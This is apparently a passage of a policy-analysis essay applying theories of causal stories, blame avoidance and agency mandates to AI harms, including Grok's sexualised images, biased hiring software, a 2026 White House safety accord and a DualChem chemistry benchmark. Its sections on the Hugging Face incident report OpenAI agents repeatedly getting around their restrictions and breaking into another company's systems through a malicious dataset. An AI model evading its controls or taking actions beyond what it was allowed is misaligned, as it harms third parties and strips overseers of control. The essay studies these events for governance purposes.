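The act's causal story traces the harm to the person who publishes the image, so the law barely covers the companies whose software makes it. That gap became obvious around the new year of 2026, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

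Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company that makes Grok, said that users who made illegal content would face the consequences. This was the same story of intent, which blamed the user. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California investigated the companies, on the theory that anyone could have predicted what people would do with such a feature. This newer causal story extended blame to the toolmakers. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, starting in December.

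### Discrimination by algorithms

American lawyers have argued for half a century over whether discrimination requires intent. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group much more than others, without sufficient justification. In Stone's terms, disparate treatment is an intentional cause and disparate impact is usually an inadvertent one.

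The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that either measured ability to do the work. Under the rule Congress later wrote into statute, a worker first has to show that a specific practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to prove the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that would have done less harm.

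Most claims about biased software depend on this rule. Amazon, for example, built an experimental program to rate job applicants and trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned the project. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Amazon wanted to reject women, and the program itself had no prejudice that someone could prove in court.

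A lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, shows why it matters whether a harm is said to be intentional. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed Derek Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated against him on purpose, but allowed his claim of disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent, to continue.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first broad state AI law in the United States. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. Requiring reasonable care is the natural remedy for harm that people cause by carelessness. When Governor Jared Polis signed the bill, he complained in a letter that it regulated results regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to reconsider.

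The federal government went further than Polis and attacked the whole idea of disparate impact. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed. His administration argued that employers who fear a statistical gap will hire by race to avoid it, so the rule itself causes intentional discrimination. In December, another order claimed that Colorado's act might force AI models to produce false results. In this story, anti-discrimination law causes the harm, and the victims are applicants who lose jobs to quotas.

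Colorado weakened its act soon afterwards. The legislature had already postponed it to June 2026. In April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the suit. In May, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results and offer human review.

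Disparate-impact statutes remain in force, so people can still sue employers. But the risk has moved down the traction scale without any evidence that the harm has shrunk. Europe also treated the two harms differently. The deal that added the EU's ban on intimate-image systems also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, to December 2027.

The contrast supports Stone's theory, but it is not a clean test because the two laws also differed in the burden they imposed. The deepfake law required little of most businesses, and Meta, Google and other large technology companies backed it. Colorado's act would have bound thousands of employers, lenders and software firms. Stone argues that a causal story is more likely to succeed when its remedy places little burden on the powerful, so her theory would predict the same result whether the clear villain or the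 light burden was responsible. A better test would need a harm with a clear villain and an expensive remedy.

### Where loss of control fits

Loss of control is difficult to place in Stone's table, which lists machines that run amok as accidents, alongside earthquakes. That made sense for the machines of 1989, since an exploding boiler is not pursuing anything. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working towards a result and kept finding new ways around the company's restrictions.

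Each of the other categories also fits only part of the case. OpenAI trained the agents and gave them a test to pass, which suggests a mechanical cause, but mechanical causes produce results that somebody wanted, and nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in. Calling the cause inadvertent describes the company's conduct reasonably well but leaves out the agents' conduct, which is what worries specialists. Calling it intentional accounts for the agents' persistence, but the usual remedies for intentional harm are deterrence, shame and punishment, and it is unclear how any of them would work on software.

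The table rests on the assumption that only people have purposes. At Hugging Face, people gave the agents a goal and the agents found the method. In the worst cases that specialists fear, a system would pursue a goal nobody gave it, so the action would be guided and the consequences intended, but not by a person. Philosophers disagree about whether software can intend anything. Politically, it may be enough that the system behaves as if it does, because officials then have to respond to something that, unlike an earthquake, adapts to their precautions.

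Campaigners have not settled on one causal story either. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos on the future of AI. One, from Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a misaligned superintelligence would set out to disempower humanity. It also criticises AI companies and researchers for not approaching the problem seriously. Blame falls on the machine in the first story and on the companies in the second. An outright halt to development would address both, but safety standards for companies would mainly address negligence.

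In the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto, the danger comes from regulators and pessimists who hold technology back. In a third text, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, attributes AI's harms to existing inequalities of power and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. With only one text per camp, the comparison shows how far apart the stories can be but not how many people believe each.

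### Rival accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The press gave at least two causal stories within days of OpenAI's announcement. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the models "went rogue". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) said that the models had "inadvertently" broken in. Stone applied that word to people who fail to foresee the results of their actions. Here it makes the break-in sound like a slip, although the models had been trying to get into the system. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* kept more distance by presenting the rogue models as OpenAI's explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said only that the company had "had a significant security incident".

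Four accounts of the attack have been in circulation, and each one points to a different remedy.

| Account | Cause in Stone's terms | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue model | Accident, or intent without a human | Ways to shut models down, and research on controlling them |
| Careless developer | Inadvertent | Rules for safe testing, inspections, prompt reporting |
| Weak defences | Inadvertent, by the victim | Better security at every likely target |
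| Industry race | Complex | Limits that bind all competitors, including foreign ones |

Lawmakers took up the rogue-model account almost at once. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors had a solution ready before this problem became public, much as Kingdon would expect.

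The remedy only partly fits the attack. A shutdown order helps only if someone knows an attack is under way, and OpenAI learned of this one about a week after it ended. The bill also requires companies to report only a short list of serious events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitors, and only if they happen outside "structured testing". The agents were taking a test when they broke out, so a company could argue that the exemption covers such a case. The counterargument seems stronger, since an attack on somebody else's computers is arguably no longer a test.

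The careless-developer account has the best evidence, since OpenAI went on testing after both the June alert and the July outage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, added that the models had apparently been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. By OpenAI's own timeline, it did not know for almost all of the ten days that its models were responsible, which makes the delay a failure of monitoring. That is still carelessness, whereas the concealment that the headline could suggest would be intentional.

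OpenAI also had a say in who would fix the problem. It announced that its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review and that the security firm CrowdStrike would help check the findings. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, to assess what the agents had done. These were serious reviewers, and the independent study was more critical than a public relations exercise would have been. But the company under suspicion had chosen them, whereas the American government sends its own investigators after a plane crash.

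Few people have pressed the weak-defences account, perhaps because it means blaming a sympathetic victim, but it has some basis. According to Axios, the agents got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two ways of running code in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline, and then moved through its internal systems. Any company that processes files from strangers is similarly exposed. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. People who favour open models can take this as evidence that defenders need free access to capable AI, a conclusion that hardly follows from the rogue-model account.

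According to the race account, companies rush tests of dangerous models because their rivals do. It is the most ambitious of the four accounts and the hardest to confirm from this incident. OpenAI's quick return to testing in July is consistent with it, but ordinary overconfidence would explain that return just as well. The account also has the weakness Stone expected of complex causes, because no single company can end a race and no single government has authority over all the competitors. It may still be the most important account if similar failures keep happening at different firms.

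### Do stories move legislators?

Stone supported her argument with historical cases. Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, ran an experiment on the related question of whether lawmakers respond more to stories or to expert information about AI. In late 2021, they and a non-partisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six randomly assigned messages, with an invitation to a December webinar on AI.

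Some messages told a story, either about competition between the United States and China or about Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake after facial recognition software misidentified him. Other messages gave neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The researchers also varied whether a message stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. They counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar.

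Legislators who received a story engaged 30 percent more than the control group. Expert information worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that stories work better than facts. The economic and ethical messages also worked about equally well, among legislators of both parties. Legislators engaged much more overall in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed an AI law.

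The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislator to look at an unfamiliar subject. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the result came from interested legislators seeking out stories. But a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and staff may have opened many of the emails. The 30 percent is also a relative increase, so a rise from 10 to 13 legislators in a hundred would produce it.

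The design also provides little evidence about the part of Stone's theory that matters most here, because Schiff and Schiff compared stories with facts rather than a story of intent with a story of accident. The legislators in the study did not hear rival stories about the same harm, whereas legislators did after the Hugging Face attack. The study also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators in 2026 have heard many stories about AI, so one more email would probably have less effect.

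### Bacchi's objection

Stone describes causal stories as something people use against their opponents. The political scientist Carol Bacchi starts from the policy itself. She argues that every proposal contains a view of what the problem is, which an analyst can find by working backwards from the remedy. If a government offers women training courses to get more of them into senior jobs, it represents the problem as women's lack of training. This leaves out employers' behaviour, whether or not anybody meant to protect employers.

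Carol Bacchi sets out a method called "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" in *Analysing Policy* (2009). Analysts use it to examine what a policy assumes about a problem, how that view came about, what it leaves unquestioned, what effects it has and how people might challenge it.

Mark and Morison apply this method to official documents on automated decisions from 2020 to early 2025. They find that the United States represents the problem as an "innovation gap", the European Union as a "trust deficit" and China as a "stability risk". Each representation suits a different kind of rule, such as fewer restrictions for an innovation gap or rights and safeguards for a trust deficit. But they find that all three governments softened their regulation after 2024. Something other than their differing representations must explain this shared shift. Mark and Morison point to investment, rapid technical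 progress and competition, which are easier to explain with Stone's theory because it considers interests.

Bacchi's approach is more useful for noticing which questions people stop asking once a policy is settled. Stone's theory can explain who won in Colorado, since the industry and the federal government told a story about false results and quotas, and the legislature retreated. Bacchi's approach would show that the replacement law represents the problem as applicants not knowing that a machine has judged them, because it mainly requires notices and explanations. An applicant may learn exactly how the software scored her, but the law will do little to address whether it scores women lower than men.

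## Blame: who is held responsible and who avoids it

A causal story explains how a harm came about, and blame adds the judgment that somebody should have prevented it. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood says blame requires people to see the harm as avoidable and to see some person or organisation as having been able to avoid it. Because blame depends on these perceptions, an official who did nothing wrong can be blamed for a flood, and a negligent one can escape blame if everybody treats the flood as an act of God.

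Each part also gives the accused a defence. They can say that nobody could have prevented the harm, or that preventing it was someone else's job. OpenAI could hardly make the second argument about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were its own, so the dispute has been about whether the attack was avoidable. In July, the company called the break-in "unprecedented", which suggested that nobody could have been ready for it. In late September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, the attack was much more avoidable than it looked in July.

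### Why officials fear blame

In "The Politics of Blame Avoidance" (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that officeholders usually care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters punish losses more than they reward gains. A pensioner who loses $50 a month is more likely to remember it on election day than one who gains $50. A policy that takes from one group exactly what it gives to another therefore tends to lose votes for its sponsors.

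Research on American elections gave Weaver's premise some support. In 1975, Howard Bloom and Douglas Price found that the president's party lost votes in congressional elections when incomes fell, but did not gain as much when incomes rose. Later studies have not always found this asymmetry. The premise may describe what politicians fear better than how voters behave, though that fear would be enough for most of Weaver's argument.

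If officials try to avoid blame, they are likely to do little about AI risks before a disaster and to act hastily after one. A limit on powerful models would impose immediate losses on companies, investors and users, who would know whom to blame, while officials would get little credit for preventing an attack. After an attack, officials who had ignored warnings would be blamed. Public warnings therefore matter even when they change nothing at the time, because they make it harder for officials to claim later that they didn't know about the risk.

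Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame. The table pairs each with something AI companies have done that resembles it.

| Weaver's strategy | What the officeholder does | A resemblance among AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up at all | Lobbying Congress to stop states from passing AI laws |
| Redefine the issue | Finds an option that hides or spreads the losses | Presenting the Hugging Face attack mainly as a cybersecurity problem |
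| Throw good money after bad | Spends money so that nobody suffers the loss | Offering money to towns that host data centres |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the costly decision | Leaving judgments about safety to an outside auditor |
| Find a scapegoat | Blames somebody else | Elon Musk's warning that Grok's users would face the consequences |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Backs the popular side | Supporting the Take It Down Act |
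| Circle the wagons | Spreads blame among as many decision-makers as possible | Signing a joint safety accord with competitors |
| Stop me before I kill again | Asks for a rule that removes his own discretion | Asking government to regulate AI |

A resemblance doesn't prove a motive. Meta and Google may have supported the Take It Down Act because they agreed with it.

### How far the list fits companies

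Weaver wrote about politicians who want to stay in office. Voters can remove a politician at a scheduled election, while a company answers to customers, investors and courts, who may not be the people it has harmed. Most ChatGPT users, for example, lost nothing in the Hugging Face attack and had little reason to cancel their subscriptions. A company can also turn blame into a financial cost, by buying insurance or settling a lawsuit, in a way that a senator can't.

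Legal liability gives companies reasons both to stay quiet and to disclose problems. An apology may become evidence in court, so lawyers tend to advise saying little. But a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious risks, including embarrassing ones.

In Weaver's account, politicians can also avoid blame by giving up credit, for instance by handing an unpopular decision to an independent commission. AI companies find this harder because they sell their models' abilities as their own achievement. A company that advertises an agent as able to work unsupervised for days can't easily claim that it had no control over what the agent did in that time. The strategies that carry over best to AI companies are those that don't depend on elections, such as finding scapegoats and sharing blame with competitors.

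### Presentation, delegation and policy

Presentation, one of Hood's three kinds of blame avoidance, means changing how people see the harm, through excuses, timing or a change of subject. After the government cancelled school exams in England in 2020 because of COVID-19, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to set grades. It lowered almost 40 percent of teachers' assessments, and the government abandoned the results within days. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, but the formula had done roughly what ministers asked for, which was to keep grades in line with earlier years.

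Ministers can delegate a decision so that someone else is responsible if it goes wrong. Ofqual was formally independent of the ministers who had set its goal. Its chief regulator resigned in August 2020, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, kept his job for another year. He was still heavily criticised, because the public can blame a minister for a delegated decision if it thinks the minister is really in charge.

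The third kind is the choice of policy, where officials or companies pick rules and services that leave them less open to blame. They can follow a written procedure strictly, do whatever their competitors do, put the risk on the user, or stop offering the service. In November 2025, for example, the chatbot company Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after parents of teenagers who had died sued it. The ban probably also protected some children. A measure can both limit blame and protect people, so showing that a company wanted to avoid blame is a weak argument that its safety measure is useless.

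### Can a company blame its agent?

When an automated system causes harm, blame often goes to the person nearest to it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had also faulted Uber's safety procedures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person absorbs blame for a system they only partly controlled.

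The Hugging Face agents had no driver to blame, which leaves the company and the software. A class action filed in San Francisco seeks to hold OpenAI responsible. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises *Wired*'s report on the suit, which a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. They allege that the break-in violated California's main anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. They also argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company, and Duball reports that they base this on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

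Another California law, AB 316, supports the argument more directly. Since January 2026, it has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In Hood's terms, it rules out the claim that the machine alone was responsible. Defendants can still use other defences, such as arguing that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

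The plaintiffs' harder problem is proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. The anti-hacking statute covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer system without permission, and OpenAI did not know about the break-in until it was over. The plaintiffs can reply that staff knew from May that agents were getting around restrictions, but that is not the same as knowing that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. The plaintiffs also have to show damage or loss, and the attack did little harm to anyone but Hugging Face. The suit may matter more for what it forces OpenAI to disclose than for any money the plaintiffs win.

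Florida has also gone to court over AI. State lawsuits differ politically from private ones because most state attorneys general are elected. An attorney general who sues an AI company can win credit for assigning blame. Weaver's account tends to give this motive less attention because it focuses on avoiding blame.

### A bill to make developers answerable

Federal hacking law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally enter computers without authorisation, but a developer whose agent breaks in without being told to may not have intended the break-in. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have announced an AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. It would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents are responsible for hacking, as LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles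 rogue AI risks, accountability*.

Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the senators that the Hugging Face attack had exposed gaps in the law against cyberattacks. He suggested letting consumers sue the developers and deployers of agents that commit cyberattacks. For serious injuries and deaths, he recommended strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove that the company was careless.

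Strict liability suits this kind of harm because the company holds the evidence of any carelessness, in emails and test records that outsiders may never see, and only the company can change how it tests its models. But a careful developer pays as much as a reckless one for the same accident. Ohm's strict liability standard would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt. Criminal penalties would give companies more reason to withhold information, and much of what is known about that attack comes from OpenAI's own reports. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce that problem.

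### Warning investors

Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Its leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters reporting that Basu cites. It also warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world harm from errors or misalignment in systems that act on their own, according to another Reuters report that Duball describes.

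Companies put gloomy warnings in a prospectus partly so that investors will find it harder to claim the company hid the danger if the share price collapses after a disaster. This form of blame avoidance works only against investors. For anyone else who gets hurt, the same warning helps to show that the company foresaw the harm and went ahead, which is close to what Stone meant by a calculated risk. The warnings are weak evidence of how dangerous the company's leaders think AI is, because lawyers write them to be as broad as possible, though few companies have reason to mention the end of humanity at all.

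### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump signed a short statement on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83*, say that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI.

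Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
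4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

American law has required something very similar for company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Listed companies must have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But the act also created a public board to inspect the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

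The "Super Intelligence" safety accord between Trump and six AI companies creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. The accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

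The president delegates, in Hood's sense, the job of judging safety to the companies, and the companies delegate part of it to auditors and board members. If a model then does serious damage, the White House can blame the company, and the company can blame an auditor who approved its controls. Such blame can destroy an auditor, as the scandal over Enron's accounts destroyed Arthur Andersen.

But Trump did not behave much like a man avoiding blame. Officeholders who want distance from a decision let others announce it. Trump signed the accord as president, compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", in remarks quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which opponents will surely quote after the next incident. He will find it hard to refuse the blame because he has already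 taken the credit. He justified delegating on practical grounds, telling reporters that the models are complex and very hard for outsiders to get into.

The accord's defenders have a reasonable case. Congress was at an impasse, and Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made earlier proposals obsolete and consensus was elusive. A voluntary agreement was available within weeks, while a law might have taken years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judges the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warns that other questions remain unanswered.

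Critics say that promises without penalties change little. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, including controls like those that OpenAI's agents got past in July. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted a law giving independent researchers the same access as employees throughout a model's development. That could be far more access than a company gives an auditor it hires to check its controls.

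The record of earlier promises supports the critics. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced commitments from seven AI companies. Some involved outside oversight, but the announcement did not say who would audit the companies or hold them to account (Fortune, 2023). The companies later kept some commitments much better than others, and did especially badly on protecting the files that contain their models. In the chemical industry, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the voluntary Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members during a period when the programme had no real sanctions.

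Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. The safety institute that American plants founded after Three Mile Island inspects its members closely and is backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. The accord has no such regulator, though the companies' promises may be a little more enforceable than they look, because the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, can treat a broken public promise as deception.

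The accord has become more specific since September. In early December, the White House said the six companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Deadlines make blame easier to assign because anyone can see whether a company has missed one, but they don't help outsiders judge whether an audit was thorough unless somebody publishes the results.

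### Why companies ask for rules

Weaver's last strategy for avoiding blame, "stop me before I kill again", offers one explanation for why several AI companies have asked government to regulate them. Politicians sometimes want a rule that stops them from doing what competition would otherwise push them to do. In the early 1970s, Democrats in Congress won credit by voting for generous increases in Social Security pensions. Many Republicans thought the increases too large but did not dare to vote against them. They supported tying pensions automatically to prices so that they would no longer face that choice.

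An AI company could be in much the same position. Its leaders may think everyone should slow down but refuse to do so alone, because a competitor would take the lead. A rule that binds every company would solve this problem. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing development, has made a similar argument.

Hawley's explanation at the hearing was less flattering. He said AI executives admit their products are out of control, deny responsibility, and then ask for an antitrust exemption and for regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations". The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large companies can afford audits and board committees more easily than small ones can. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is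 keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House discussed rules for advanced models with the biggest AI companies in August 2026 and then kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller labs.

The antitrust request doesn't settle the question. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, so a sincere company might need an exemption as much as a scheming one. A better test is whether companies support rules that would cost them something and that somebody else would enforce. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, was such a test, and the results were mixed:

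- OpenAI opposed the bill and said that regulation should be federal, although Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier.
- Google and Meta opposed it too.
- Anthropic pressed for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.
- Musk supported it, although his own company would have had to comply.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

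OpenAI's record on that bill fits Stigler's account better than Weaver's, since the company welcomed regulation in general but opposed a specific bill with an enforcer. Anthropic's record is harder to classify. It supported a bill that would have bound it, after helping to remove some of the provisions that would have restricted it most. Sincere concern could explain this, as could a wish for rules that matched its existing practices.

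The motives can also coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. A single company can include people with each kind of motive. Whatever the signatories wanted in September, the accord does not fit "stop me before I kill again", a strategy that depends on a rule that takes a choice away. Under the accord, each company can still decide for itself whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

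## Agency mandates: which part of government owns the problem

When Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems, it could go to law enforcement, because breaking into computers is a crime. But the break-in resulted from a loss of control over OpenAI's agents, which had been getting around their restrictions since May, and no American agency had the job of asking why or the power to make the company answer.

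A problem that falls within an existing agency's mandate tends to move faster because the agency already has staff who understand the harm, a budget to pay them and the legal powers to act. Its officials also have a motive to claim the problem, since a growing threat in their field helps to justify next year's budget, and critics will blame them if they ignore it. On the traction scale, such a problem can go from an official mention (step 1) to enforcement (step 5) without a vote in any legislature, while a problem that no agency owns has to wait for legislators to agree on where to put a new office, what it may do and how much it may spend.

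### Why agencies turn problems away

Officials don't take on every problem they could. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued, against the common view, that agency leaders usually care less about growth than about autonomy, meaning a clear task that no rival performs and few outsiders meddle with. Staff come to see the agency's core task as its real work, and they resist or neglect jobs that seem unrelated to it. Wilson advised agency heads who wanted to keep their autonomy to refuse such jobs, be wary of joint projects with other agencies, and avoid work that makes powerful enemies.

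One of his examples is the FBI, which stayed out of drug enforcement under J. Edgar Hoover, partly because Hoover feared that traffickers' money would corrupt his agents. The bureau gained shared authority over federal drug crimes only in 1982, ten years after Hoover died.

Preventing loss of control of AI is the kind of job Wilson told agency heads to refuse. It is unlike the work of nearly every agency, would require several departments to cooperate, and involves rich, well-connected companies. Officials might therefore refuse it even if they believed the warnings. Because Wilson's theory allows agencies to seek some tasks and refuse others, it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. Its most useful prediction is that officials will take up the parts of a new problem that resemble what they already do.

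### How nuclear power lost its protectors

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) how a problem can pass from one owner to another. A *policy image*, the way people commonly understand and feel about a policy, influences which institutions, or venues, make decisions about it, and the venues influence the image in turn. People who see a technology as an engineering achievement tend to leave it to engineers. If they come to see it as a danger to health, then doctors, judges and local politicians can claim a role in deciding about it, and they spread the negative image further. A group that is losing in one venue therefore has reason to look for another where its chances are better, which political scientists call venue shopping.

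Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power, for which they coded the tone of decades of magazine articles and traced which congressional committees held hearings. From 1946, one agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety, and one joint committee of Congress oversaw it. Magazines in the 1950s mostly wrote about cheap power and scientific progress. Coverage turned critical around the end of the 1960s, as environmental groups and some of the commission's own scientists raised doubts about safety. Opponents took their case to licensing hearings, state regulators and the courts, and more congressional committees began to hold hearings. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety to a new regulator, and abolished the joint committee three years later.

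Orders for new reactors had largely stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the industry's decline. The new image and venues are a plausible explanation, but construction costs were also rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. It is hard to say how much each contributed, partly because the new regulation raised costs.

People see AI in several ways, and each view suggests a different part of government to take charge of it. Those who see it as a source of economic growth will leave it to the Commerce Department, while those who see it as a weapon will look to the intelligence agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a natural choice to oversee AI as a consumer product, and emergency managers are a natural choice to handle it as a source of disasters.

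### Problems that cross many agencies

Some problems fit several mandates at once. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism became a concern for officials in charge of borders, ports, food, public health and emergency relief, who had previously had little to do with one another. Congress merged 22 agencies into a Department of Homeland Security, but *Constructing Homeland Security* (2011), by Peter May, Ashley Jochim and Joshua Sapotichne, judged the result "anemic". It found that officials in the different fields never agreed on what homeland security was, the new department could not unite them, and few organised groups outside government supported the effort as a whole.

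Congress also kept its old committee divisions. The official commission on the attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the new department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which joined the department in 2003, had to fit disaster relief into an organisation that Congress had created to stop terrorists. Many critics blamed this for the agency's poor response to Hurricane Katrina two years later.

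The case is a reason for caution about appointing a coordinator or merging the relevant offices, the obvious remedy for AI. A reorganisation can put people in the same department without changing what they think their job is.

### Weapons and hacking had owners already

Government agencies were already responsible for biological, chemical and cyber threats before AI misuse became a concern. In the United States, health and agriculture officials license the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, the Energy Department guards nuclear secrets, and a federal agency founded in 2018 helps to defend computer networks. Britain has had a National Cyber Security Centre since 2016. Because these officials already saw pathogens and hackers as government's business, they only had to accept that AI might make a familiar threat worse.

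A chemistry test shows how agency mandates affect priorities. In February 2025, the company Scale AI agreed to develop tests of AI models with the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The resulting test, DualChem, has 600 questions on topics such as how to make a particular molecule, where the same process could be used for good or bad purposes.

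Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Researchers expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These scores don't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, since answering chemistry questions correctly is only one part of that work. The questions are secret, so companies cannot train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy.

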